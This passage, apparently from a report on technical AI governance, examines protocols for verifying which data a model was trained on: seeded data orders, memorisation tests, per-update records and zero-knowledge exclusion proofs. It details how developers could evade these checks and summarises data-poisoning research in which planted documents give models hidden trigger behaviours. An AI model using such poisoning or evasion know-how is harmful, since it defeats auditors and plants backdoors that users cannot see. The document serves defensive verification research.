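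The Prover can still try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The number *r* allows about 4.3 billion, and adding a space to any document gives another 4.3 billion. But to explain weights it already has, the Prover would need a seed from which honest training leads to those weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding one would take an impractical number of attempts. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model does, so a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 equivalent arrangements. Honest training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. If these arrangements lie far apart, very few starting points lead close to the one the Prover has.

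This argument fails for simple linear models, where training from any starting weights ends at the same final weights. Choi and colleagues leave open which assumptions would guarantee that the arrangements lie far apart in a larger network, though a Verifier can estimate the distances for a given model by swapping its units. They also treat the hash function as perfectly random, though no real hash function is.

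A Prover that plans its lie before training can get around the seed. It could compute the seed from a list without the novel, use the starting weights and data order that the seed gives, and also train on the novel between the declared batches. Every hash would match, so the Verifier has to look for signs of the undeclared training in the checkpoints.

### Memorisation tests

Language models temporarily overfit to the text they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues use this to check, without replaying anything, whether a checkpoint really came from the data listed before it. They score how well the model at checkpoint W has memorised a text *d*:

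M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts at W − loss on d at W

They then measure how much the score changed over segment *i*, the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts falls from 3.40 to 3.35 over a segment, while the loss on one article falls from 3.42 to 3.27. The article's score, which is the held-out average minus the article's loss, rises by 0.10, from −0.02 to 0.08. Comparing the article with the held-out average removes the general improvement that training brings to all text.

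The held-out texts are the last items in the order that the seed produces, so the Prover can't choose them. They also come from the same shuffled collection as the training texts. This avoids a problem with tests on finished models, where an outsider has to compare an old novel with recent ones that may differ from it in ways other than whether the model was trained on them.

In the GPT-2 run, the average score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and most individual texts showed the same effect. The effect then faded gradually. When Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with the data in a different random order, the pattern disappeared. They could often detect the original pattern using 1 per cent of the data, and sometimes using 0.1 per cent.

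They also tested three Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of the training data. In the smallest, with 70 million weights, the effect weakened as training went on, and by the last checkpoints the scores of trained and held-out texts largely overlapped. The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the one with a billion weights it was still visible at the end of training.

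Later research supports the general pattern. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes runs in which the researchers inserted the same passages 256 times. Memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked once the model had trained on all of them, and then declined. The effect may vary in strength during a run, though. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through. A Verifier therefore shouldn't assume that a threshold set for one part of a run will work for another.

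The Verifier first uses these scores to check the order of the data. It finds the median jump over a sample from the whole dataset, then counts how many texts from the declared segment have a larger jump. If the segment has no special connection with the checkpoint, each text has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the median. With 100 texts, the chance that 65 or more exceed it is about 1 in 570. The Verifier can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs few texts for each one. The test can show which segment a text belonged to, but not its position within the segment.

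### How much of the declared data could be missing?

A Prover might declare a whole segment but train on only part of it. To detect this, the Verifier sets a cutoff so that a small share *q* of held-out texts, such as 10 per cent, have jumps below it. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below the cutoff, while texts the Prover skipped should do so about as often as held-out texts.

Let κ be the share of the segment that the Prover skipped and *f* the share of trained texts that fall below the cutoff. The share of all the declared texts below it is then

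(1 − κ)f + κq

Since (1 − κ)f can't be negative, the total is at least κq. Dividing by *q* gives an upper bound on the omitted share:

κ ≤ λ = (share of declared texts below the cutoff) / (share of held-out texts below the cutoff)

If 3 per cent of the declared texts and 10 per cent of the held-out texts fall below the cutoff, λ is 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 declared texts, 30 would be below the cutoff. About one in ten skipped texts falls below it, so at most about 300 texts were skipped. The real number is lower if the model trained on some of those 30. If *f*, the share of trained texts that fall below the cutoff, were 1 per cent, the Prover would have skipped about 22 per cent of the segment.

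The bound assumes that the Prover skipped texts at random. A dishonest Prover could instead skip near-copies of other texts in the same segment, and training on those other texts would also improve the model's predictions for the skipped copies. If only 2 per cent of the skipped texts fell below the cutoff instead of 10 per cent, skipping half the segment would add only one percentage point to the declared share below the cutoff, and λ could be as low as 10 per cent. Choi and colleagues also assume that skipping data leaves the cutoff unchanged. They found that even with random omissions, the estimate was sometimes slightly below the true rate.

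### The combined protocol

The Verifier receives the training transcript and the finished weights, then works through these steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
2. Hash the dataset to get the seed, then use the seed to recompute the order of the data and the set of held-out texts.
3. Check that the starting weights match the seed, and reject the transcript if they don't.
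4. In every segment, sample about 1 per cent of the texts and run the order test and the omission test. Also check that the loss on held-out texts changes smoothly, and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
5. Put any segment that fails a check on a list for replay, and add a few segments chosen at random. If a segment still fails the order test with a larger sample, the Verifier can also reject the transcript outright.
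6. Replay the listed segments and compare each result with the recorded checkpoint.

For the replay, the Verifier divides the error by the average distance that the recorded and replayed weights moved:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

Here Ŵᵢ is the replayed result and ε is the tolerance. This measure catches forgeries that use a near-zero learning rate, which defeated the original Proof-of-Learning checks. Replaying such a forgery leaves the weights at Wᵢ₋₁, which gives a score of 2, the worst possible.

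The tests in step 4 require only the model's losses, which take about a third as much computation per text as training. The Verifier calculates them for the sampled texts at two checkpoints, for an equal number of texts from the whole training set, and for an equal number of held-out texts. That makes four sets:

4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3 per cent of the training compute

For a run of 10^25 FLOP, this is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models. If the run is divided into 18 equal segments, replaying each segment adds another 5.6 per cent of the training compute, so replaying two brings the total to about 12.4 per cent.

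How much computation verification takes depends on settings that Choi and colleagues leave for future work, including how unusual a segment's movement must be before the Verifier replays it. A stricter threshold catches more false reports but also makes the Verifier replay more honest segments.

### Tests against three kinds of false record

Choi and colleagues simulated gluing, in which the Prover joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. A developer could use gluing to hide early training on the novel by replacing the real early checkpoints with those of a clean run. In the simulation, the first nine checkpoints came from one GPT-2 run and the rest from another. The weights moved much further at the join than in the neighbouring segments. The model after the join also showed no memorization of the data in the segments before it, whereas an honest run would still have shown faint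 memorization.

A Prover can avoid the sudden movement by interpolation, filling the gap with invented checkpoints along a straight line. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint, then interpolated to a final one. By spacing the invented checkpoints carefully, they reproduced the expected curve of held-out loss exactly. The memorisation test still exposed the forgery using 1 per cent of the data, because the invented checkpoints showed no particular memorisation of the segments listed before them. They got the same result when they interpolated between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the largest Pythia model.

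Choi and colleagues note that a forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the declared data to create the missing memorisation. They think this extra training might be detectable as unusually large weight changes, but they report no test of this.

To test for omissions, the researchers trained GPT-2 while skipping none, 5 per cent, 50 per cent or 95 per cent of a segment. They calculated the bound λ from 1 per cent of the data, with 20 random samples for each case. λ consistently separated complete segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5 per cent was missing. For honest training, the bound was also tight in the Pythia models with 410 million and a billion weights, but loose in the one with 70 million. Saving fewer checkpoints weakened the bound only a little. In the largest model, with 5,000 updates between checkpoints, λ was about 5 per cent for complete segments.

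A high λ is a reason to replay a segment, but it does not by itself prove that data are missing. Small omissions are possible even when λ is low. Each segment of the GPT-2 run has about 492 million tokens, so with a bound of 5 per cent, the Prover could have skipped about 25 million of them, enough for 189 novels.

These experiments cover every kind of attack on Proof-of-Learning known at the time, except those that depend on choosing the starting weights or designing the data, which the seed is meant to block. Choi and colleagues describe the protocol as an initial proposal, since nobody has proved that it resists combinations of these attacks or attacks they did not think of.

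### Training runs and Provers that do not fit the protocol

The Prover must have its complete dataset before training starts in order to compute the seed. This rules out reinforcement learning, which most leading models now go through, because the model's own attempts at tasks become its training data. A Prover that receives its data in several large batches can compute a new seed for each batch as it arrives, but only if each batch is too big for the Prover to search through the possible orders of its data for a favorable one.

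*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which adapts the protocol for use between states, calls the random data order a powerful defence because it defeats any attack that relies on a carefully arranged sequence. It also notes that this order creates a difficulty for developers who use curriculum learning, in which data is arranged deliberately, for example from easy to hard. Choi and colleagues' scheme allows a curriculum if the order within it is random.

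The Verifier also has to read the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a Prover whose "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A replay would still reproduce every checkpoint, because the Verifier would be running the same code. A subtler version would use a loss function that pulls the model towards a chosen target. Memorisation tests might expose this version, since the declared text would have less effect on the weights.

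Confidentiality is a serious practical obstacle because the Prover has to show the Verifier its data, weights and code, which may be its most valuable trade secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could hand over only hashes, then bring the files themselves for the checks to a secure cluster that both sides trust and that is not connected to any outside network. Arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree would let the Prover reveal individual items without disclosing the rest. Testing a 1 per cent sample would then expose much less than handing over everything, although a full replay of a segment still needs all of that segment's data.

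Replaying segments also requires hardware that can closely reproduce the original run, which is hard for a Verifier if the developer uses its own specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having the Prover retrain a suspicious segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The Verifier would then apply the whole protocol to the new record. For example, with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints in a segment of 1,000 updates, a single replay would cover only 50 updates. The Verifier could repeat the process until the replays were short enough for it to run.

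The protocol does not help the Verifier discover a model that the Prover never disclosed. Choi and colleagues compare the protocol to inspections under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, in which each side examined launchers the other had declared.

### When the Prover adds undeclared data

Memorisation tests can't detect data addition. As Liu and Sharma observe, a model can overfit to all the declared data in the right order and still have trained on undeclared data.

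Choi and colleagues simulated this attack by adding data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either the first, the tenth or the last. They added either 50 per cent more web text of the same kind or 5 per cent more text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The memorisation test showed no difference even with 50 per cent added. But the weights moved further than usual in the altered segments, and a replay with only the declared data ended further from the recorded checkpoint than hardware noise would explain.

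They repeated the test on the smallest Pythia model with much less added data of the same kind, only 1/32 of a segment, and the replay still revealed the addition. The movement of the weights also showed a visible sign of it when the altered segment was in the middle of training.

The novel would add less than 0.03 per cent to a segment, far less than any of these additions. Even the 5 per cent of code would be as long as 189 copies of it. The experiments give no evidence that a replay could detect such a small addition. Choi and colleagues say that their method doesn't address small additions and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations.

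Even for a larger addition, the Verifier has to replay the right segment. If the Prover puts all the undeclared data in one segment and the weights don't move suspiciously far, the Verifier must rely on the segments it picks at random. With 18 segments and two replays, the chance of picking the altered one is 2/18, or 11 per cent. For *a* altered segments and two replays, the chance of picking at least one is

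1 − [(18 − a)/18 × (17 − a)/17]

| Segments with undeclared data | Chance of replaying one, with two replays | With nine replays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 18 | 11% | 50% |
| 3 of 18 | 31% | 90% |
| 9 of 18 | 76% | more than 99.9% |
| Cost of the replays, as a share of training | 11% | 50% |

Spreading the data over many segments makes the Prover more likely to be caught, provided each segment still contains enough of it to stand out from the noise. It also makes the weights move more throughout the run instead of producing a spike in one place. The protocol therefore replays some segments at random, even when nothing looks suspicious, because the Verifier needs them to work out how far the weights should have moved.

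The Prover therefore does better to put everything in one segment, as long as it can hide the extra movement. It could do this by skipping an equal amount of declared data. The omission test would catch a large exchange, but not one the size of the novel, which fills about 127 of the 480,000 stretches of text in a GPT-2 segment. A 1 per cent sample would include only one or two of the skipped stretches, and each would have about a 10 per cent chance of falling below the cutoff.

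Lowering the learning rate for a while without declaring it would also reduce the movement. Choi and colleagues don't know whether a developer could do this without making the model worse. Their method also can't detect small direct changes to the weights, which a developer could use to plant a backdoor.

### Why this is an obstacle to proving exclusion

Memorisation tests give good evidence that the Prover used most of the data on its list, which helps a regulator check whether a developer carried out the safety training it reported. A claim of exclusion requires evidence of the reverse, that everything the Prover used is on the list. The tests help with this mainly by limiting how much declared data the Prover could have left out of training to make room for undeclared data. The seed prevents the Prover from rewriting the list after training, but the list may already have been incomplete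 when the Prover hashed it.

This leaves only the replays and the changes in the weights as evidence about undeclared data in general. They may be enough to enforce a compute limit, but not to show that a particular document was not in the training data.

The novelist's one advantage is that she can give the Verifier her book. The Verifier could measure how well the model predicts it at each checkpoint and look for a sudden jump. The effect of training on the book should be easier to see soon afterward than in the finished weights. Choi and colleagues list detecting a particular item as a possible aim but report no experiment on it. The test would be a form of membership inference and would share some of its weaknesses. Training on a segment full of similar thrillers might also make the book easier to predict, and a developer could spread the chapters across the run so that no checkpoint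 showed a large jump.

A developer's claim that it did not train on exploit code covers every document of that kind, including ones the regulator has never seen, so the regulator can't verify the claim by testing only the manuals it knows about. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that the protocol is not robust to small amounts of harmful data, such as those used to insert a backdoor. It also lists as an open problem how to prove that a model was not trained on specific licensed data.

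## Can every weight update be accounted for?

Choi and colleagues' protocol can miss a small addition hidden among the thousand updates between two checkpoints. Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses system instead makes a short record of every update. They built it to make machine-learning papers easier to trust, and a public leaderboard displays runs whose records pass the checks. The system also addresses the harder part of proving that data were excluded, which is showing that the declared data are all the data used.

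### How the record works

A recording program runs beside the training code on the Prover's computers. Its first entry contains a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the code that performs each update, and a single-use number that ties the record to one training attempt. Every later entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The program signs each entry with a single-use key, then derives the next key from that key.

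For each update, the program does the following:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running averages that many training methods use to set the next move), and hashes of the batch.
2. The training code performs the update, and the program records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
3. It calculates a number between 0 and 1 from everything recorded so far. If the number is below a set threshold, such as 0.01, the program replays the update.
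4. In a replay, it runs the declared code again on the same weights and batch. It then compares the fingerprint, the whole optimiser state and one weight picked at random.

The weights after one update must match the weights before the next, so a developer can't add extra training between entries. It would have to train on undeclared data within an update and misreport what that update did, which the chain alone would not expose. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar ledger without replays, acknowledges that such checks don't prove that the training was done correctly. In Training Witnesses, the developer can't tell in advance which updates will be replayed, because the draw in step 3 depends on results it has already recorded.

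The fingerprint has to be quick to compute because the program takes it at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix (a projection) and hashes the result. For example, a projection that adds up a row of three weights, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, gives 0.8. Raising the first weight by 0.1 changes the total to 0.9. To hide the change, a cheat would have to bring the total back to 0.8 by altering at least one other weight, making at least two altered weights in all. Liu and Sharma prove more generally that if the projection takes *l* random combinations of each row, any change it misses must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row.

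The program hashes the data in two ways. One hash covers the whole batch. The other covers every run of L consecutive tokens, using the formula

h = (t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p

where the *t*s are token numbers, *a* is a fixed number and *p* is a large prime. With L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97, which is 23. If the next token is 1, the next run is 1, 4, 1, which gives 44.

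### Searching the record for the novel

To check whether the developer used the novel, the Verifier hashes every sequence of L consecutive tokens in the book and looks for those hashes in the record. If the developer trained on the unaltered text, there would be about 130,000 matches. If it didn't, the only matches should come from stock phrases, passages quoted elsewhere and the occasional coincidence.

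This search requires the novel and the record, but not the rest of the training data. Liu and Sharma are unclear on this point. In their overview, they say that a Verifier with only the finished weights can confirm that test questions were not in the training data, but also that catching a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a sample requires access to the data, even though test questions are withheld samples. The Verifier does need access to the training data to check the declared dataset as a whole, or to check for a kind of text, such as exploit code, for which it has no complete list of items to hash.

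Detecting near-copies also requires access, because the hashes match only exact runs of L tokens. If L is 50, changing every fiftieth token of the novel, 2,600 tokens in all, removes every match.

A developer could also use the update code to disguise the text. It might swap the token numbers according to a secret table, record the scrambled batch, and have the code unscramble it before training. A replay would pass because it runs the same code. The developer could also store the novel inside the code, where it would take up about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per token. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the code so that it can't contain the training data, but they give no figure, and a limit small enough to keep out a whole dataset might still leave room for one book. Their Verifier sees only a hash of the code, so someone the Verifier trusts would have to read the code itself to support a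 claim that a text was excluded from training.

### Tests on models of up to two billion weights

Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this on two GPUs over 100 million tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, a full run for that model would use about 40 billion tokens. The Verifier has little work to do and can check the record as it arrives, on a single processor core, without storing all of it.

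They then substituted, added and removed training sequences without declaring it, spreading the changes evenly over the run. The system detected nearly all attacks that were large enough, by published estimates, to poison a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests could not reliably detect additions, though the comparison left out the replays that are part of their protocol.

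### How many false updates would get through?

If the program replays each update with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| False updates | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
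| 127 | 72% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The row for 127 updates applies to the novel in the GPT-2 run if the developer shuffles its 127 stretches of text into the rest of the training data. At a replay rate of 1 per cent, the chance of catching it is then 72 per cent, but it falls to 1 per cent if the developer puts all the stretches in one batch. These chances don't depend on the length of the run. The program replays about 180 of the 18,000 updates, and a single false update still goes undetected 99 times out of 100.

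A dishonest developer might repeat the whole run until the random draw misses every false update. Liu and Sharma argue that at a replay rate of 1 per cent, success would take 100 attempts on average, but that holds only for a run with about 460 false updates. With 300, the average is about 20 attempts, and with one, the first attempt will nearly always pass. They also treat any abandoned run as a failure, which prevents repeated attempts if the Verifier knows about all of them. Long runs also stop for innocent reasons, such as a broken chip, so a working scheme would need a safe way to resume the same record.

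The table is also more favourable than what Liu and Sharma prove. Their theorem covers a developer that edits the weights directly, leaves the optimiser state as honest training would have left it, and designs the edits to be invisible to the projection. A replay can then catch the edits only by checking the one weight picked at random. Suppose the projection takes 10 combinations of each row of 1,000 weights. The developer could change 11 weights in every row, or 1.1 per cent of the total, and the chance of catching the false update would be 1 per cent of 1.1 per cent, about one in 9,000. If it changed 11 weights in a single row of a model with 100 million weights, the chance would be about one in 900 million.

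An edit that small may be useless. To see whether a useful edit could escape detection, Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-weight model's predictions on chosen texts while keeping its other predictions and the projection the same. The projection detected every attempt they plotted. This is encouraging, but they tried only one family of attacks on one small model. Ordinary undeclared training is easier to catch because it would normally change both the projection and the optimiser state. The figures in the table are therefore reasonable for ordinary training.

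### How much can a model learn from a few updates?

Evidence on how little text can change a model comes mostly from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Their planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not.

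The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 per cent of the training data. A Verifier who tolerates undeclared data up to a fixed percentage would therefore allow a growing number of successful attacks as training runs grow. The Verifier needs to cap the number of undeclared documents or tokens instead.

If each of the 250 documents falls in a different update, replaying 1 per cent of updates catches the attack 92 per cent of the time. But Souly and colleagues studied outsiders, who can't choose where their documents land. A developer could put all 420,000 tokens into one of the GPT-2 run's batches of 491,520, which would reduce the chance of catching the attack to 1 per cent.

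Packing the documents together may make them less effective. In further experiments on a model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect the model needs a certain number of sequential updates to learn the behaviour, but they have not confirmed this. Continued training on clean data also slowly weakened the effect. They did not establish the smallest number of updates needed, and learning to produce gibberish after a trigger is very different from learning the plot of a novel.

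An attack on reinforcement learning may need fewer updates. Gensyn, which develops systems for training models on many people's computers, reports in *Hail to the Thief* that malicious examples corrupted reinforcement learning in as few as 20 iterations. If each iteration is one update, replaying a random 1 per cent of updates would catch the attack 18 per cent of the time.

These experiments understate what a dishonest Prover could do because they assume that each false update is one ordinary training step. The Prover could take the current weights, train on the novel for an hour, and record the result as a single update on a declared batch. The chain would remain unbroken, and the chance that the Verifier replays that update would still be 1 per cent. The Verifier should therefore count false entries in the record rather than training steps, because a single false entry can hide any amount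 of training.

An hour's gap in a record that arrives live would look odd, but the developer could probably avoid the gap by training a copy of the model elsewhere and adding the difference in weights to the main model. That update would move the weights unusually far, but the record, as Liu and Sharma describe it, stores only a hash of the projection, which doesn't show how far they moved.

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, makes better use of such signs. It seals measurements from each training step, groups the steps by those measurements, and picks random steps from each group to replay. Suppose 20 of the 18,000 updates moved the weights unusually far. A Verifier could replay half of those and 1 per cent of the rest. This would give it a 50 per cent chance of catching one large false update, with only about ten extra replays. Sampling the other updates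 at random guards against the decoys that Fang and colleagues used, which were large but genuine updates.

Penalties could make up for a low detection rate. *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme that pays people to train models on a blockchain, sets its rewards so that a worker who skips part of the training should expect to earn less. Workers who skip more save more but are also more likely to be caught, whereas a developer hiding data can get the whole benefit from one false entry. If the chance of catching that entry is 1 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain for the developer to expect a net loss from cheating.

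The direct solution is to replay more updates. To catch a single false update 95 per cent of the time, the program must replay 95 per cent of all updates, which nearly doubles the computation. Replaying every update would catch every false one, if the program doing the replays can be trusted.

### Trusting a program on the Prover's computers

The recording program runs the replays on the Prover's own chips, and the Verifier later checks only the program's records. In their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that a kind of zero-knowledge system cryptographically guarantees the program's behaviour. Such a system would be slow, so the working version uses an obfuscated program, written to hide its signing keys even from someone who can read its code. They acknowledge that they have not proved that the developer can't forge, copy or alter this program, and that this is an engineering assumption.

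Some of the program's functions share a running Python process with the developer's training code, which could be written to modify them. The program therefore hashes its own functions, rechecks the hashes at each call, and rejects certain risky operations. Liu and Sharma call this a best-effort defence. To test the whole system, they gave the software to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and a company with a valuable secret could put a team of engineers on the problem for months.

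Their threat model also assumes a weaker attacker than a regulator would want. The developer in it controls the training script, data, memory and storage as an ordinary user of the machine, whereas a large developer also controls the operating system and has physical access to the chips. Running the program in a secure area of the chip could protect it better. *ReplayAudit* lists a scheme called AFTUNE that does this, but the Verifier must then trust the hardware instead.

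Decentralised audits avoid trusting the Prover's machine by having other people rerun parts of the training. Liu and Sharma say the method closest to their own is the one Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia proposed in 2026, because it also commits to the training and checks a random sample. But that method saves full copies of the model's state for replay, which takes a lot of resources on both sides. In their own comparison, Liu and Sharma found Training Witnesses much faster.

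*OVIG* (2026) describes one such audit, in which the provider trains on a public task with a fixed batch order and publishes hashes that commit it to the saved states. A committee learns which intervals it will replay only after the provider publishes the hashes. Sampling whole intervals is less likely than sampling single updates to catch false updates that are clustered together. If the committee replays 1 per cent of intervals, each 100 updates long, a provider that puts 100 false updates in one interval has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught. Replaying 1 per cent of updates, chosen individually, would catch it 63 per cent of the time.

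A different approach, Gensyn's *Verde*, settles disputes between parties who claim to have run the same training. It finds the first step and operation on which their results differ, so a referee reruns only that operation. This exposes even one false update, but only if someone honest has repeated the whole run.

Outside auditors also need the data, the weights and machines that can reproduce the Prover's results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs how it rounded its numbers so that the auditor can round them the same way. This gave exact matches across three types of GPU, on models of up to 117 million weights. Liu and Sharma largely avoid rounding differences by replaying on the same hardware with the same compiled code. Their proof about the projection still assumes exact arithmetic, which no computer uses for training,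 so the case for its reliability in practice depends on their experiments.

### Earlier stages and reinforcement learning

The record accounts only for changes to a starting state that the Verifier knows, so it doesn't cover anything inherited from an earlier model. Liu and Sharma make no claim about this case. They assume the developer can't hide much in the starting weights because the Verifier can inspect them, but inspecting weights can't show which data was used to train them.

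For a run that starts from random weights, the Verifier could supply the random seed, or the developer could compute it from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose. A model trained in several stages needs a record for each stage, and each record has to start from the exact weights the previous one ended with. In principle, honest records always pass, so a long series of them doesn't increase the risk of rejecting an honest developer, whereas it does with Proof-of-Learning.

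Liu and Sharma say that their method works for any update that depends only on the weights, the optimiser state and the recorded batch. A reinforcement learning update can meet this condition if the batch includes the model's attempts at a task and the score each one received. However, they report no experiments on reinforcement learning, and the record would not show where the attempts came from or whether the scores were genuine.

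Some of that would need a separate check, such as the one *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes for simulated environments. An auditor repeats each recorded action from the same random seed and confirms that the result is the same. According to the paper, this does not certify the original training process or the optimiser's state. An auditor would also need records of those.

The origin of the attempts matters less to the novelist, because if the developer passed off chapters of her book as the model's attempts, the record would still contain the chapters' hashes. A scoring model that had learned from the book is harder to deal with, because it could reward writing that resembles the novel without any of the novel's text appearing in a batch.

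### Training after the record closes

When the developer releases a model, the program records a hash of its weights and a few of their values. Liu and Sharma prove that, if the hash function is secure, a model with different weights has a negligible chance of passing as the recorded one. The Verifier can therefore confirm that the file it receives came from the run. But it can't tell from the record whether the developer later trained a copy on other data and offered that copy to customers.

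This takes very little computation. Training the GPT-2 model once on the novel takes about 10^14 FLOP, or roughly one second on a modern data-centre chip. Customers who use a model over the internet can't check the hash because they never see the weights. Harmless changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, also stop the hash from matching, so an honest developer would have to declare that conversion as another update.

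Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. The developer must then match each snapshot to a declared run. Two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, so a snapshot of undeclared training would not match any declared run. But he designed the method for large runs that occupy many chips for a long time, and occasional snapshots would almost certainly miss fine-tuning that lasts only a second. To rule out such brief fine-tuning, the Verifier would have to hash the weights on the servers that customers use, and repeat the check without notice for as long as the developer makes the claim.

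## Can exclusion be proved without revealing the training data?

Training Witnesses requires the Verifier to trust a program on the Prover's own computers, and at the rates tested it replays only a small share of the updates. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove both weaknesses, because it relies on mathematics instead of a protected program and covers every update. The Verifier also never sees the data or the weights. A second, much shorter proof can then show that a particular document is not in the committed data. Researchers have built both kinds of proof, but a proof of training takes so much computation that nobody has published one for the full training of a large language model.

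### How the Prover proves a run without showing it

The Prover commits to its dataset and starting weights. It then writes each update as a set of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if the arithmetic is right.

The one-weight model from the discussion of forging, y = wx, gives a small example. Starting at w = 0, the batch {(1, 2), (1, 4)} moved the weight to 0.3. Most proof systems handle only whole numbers, so let W be ten times the old weight and W′ ten times the new one. Three equations describe the update:

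- G₁ = (W × 1 − 10 × 2) × 1
- G₂ = (W × 1 − 10 × 4) × 1
- 20 × (W − W′) = G₁ + G₂

With W = 0, the gradients are −20 and −40, so W′ must be 3, which represents a weight of 0.3. If the Prover had trained on other data and ended at 0.4, the last equation would not hold. The Prover must also show that the numbers 1, 2, 1 and 4 come from the committed dataset.

A real update involves far too many multiplications to check one by one, so the Verifier uses random tests. Suppose the Prover claims that the product of two matrices, A and B, is C. The Verifier can pick a random vector r and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B again. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their product C has rows (5, 2) and (11, 4). With r = (1, 3), both A(Br) and Cr equal (11, 23). If the Prover had changed the 11 in C to 12, Cr would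 be (11, 24) and the test would fail.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the most common methods used in proofs of neural networks. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round the Verifier sends a random number, and a lying Prover is extremely unlikely to give an answer that fits. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write as whole-number equations, so the Prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

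The Prover proves the updates one at a time, shows that each starts from the weights the previous one produced, and folds the proofs into one. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) did this for a network with 12 million weights that reads text one character at a time. The final proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to verify, and neither figure grows with the number of updates.

The Verifier then knows that training on the committed data from the committed starting weights produces the committed final weights. A single false update makes the proof fail, so a developer that secretly added the novel to one batch would almost certainly be caught.

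### Proving that the novel is not on the list

To prove that a document is absent, the Prover can arrange its commitment as a sorted Merkle tree. It hashes every document and sorts the hashes by size. It then hashes them together in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the Prover to the whole list. To show that an entry is in the list, the Prover reveals it along with one hash from each level of the tree, which lets the Verifier recompute the root.

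Suppose a dataset has eight documents, whose sorted hashes are 05, 12, 27, 31, 48, 60, 77 and 93, and the novel's hash is 40. The Prover reveals the fourth entry, 31, and the fifth, 48. The novel's hash would have to lie between them, but they are adjacent, so the novel is not in the list.

A tree of a billion documents has about 30 levels, so proving that two entries are in it takes about 60 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1.9 kilobytes. The novelist could check the proof on a phone.

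This works only if the list is sorted. If the Prover hid the novel's hash at the end of the list, 31 and 48 would still be neighbours. Someone the Verifier trusts has to check the order of the whole list once, or the Prover has to prove it in zero knowledge.

The novelist must be able to compute her book's hash herself, so the Prover can't mix a secret number into each document's hash. Without one, anyone who sees the two neighbouring hashes can test guesses about which documents they belong to. The Prover can avoid this by proving in zero knowledge that two suitable neighbours exist, without revealing them.

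The bigger problem is that the proof would still succeed if the developer had changed one character and trained on the rest of the book. It therefore shows only that the exact file is absent, which is the narrowest reading of "not trained on the novel".

The Prover could instead build the tree from every sequence of 50 consecutive tokens in the data. The GPT-2 training run's 8.8 billion tokens would give a tree with 34 levels, and proofs for all of the novel's roughly 130,000 sequences would total about 280 megabytes. That is manageable, but changing every fiftieth token of the novel would defeat this check, as it defeats the search in Training Witnesses. To rule out paraphrases, the Prover would have to run a similarity test on every document in the dataset and prove each result.

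### Joining the two proofs

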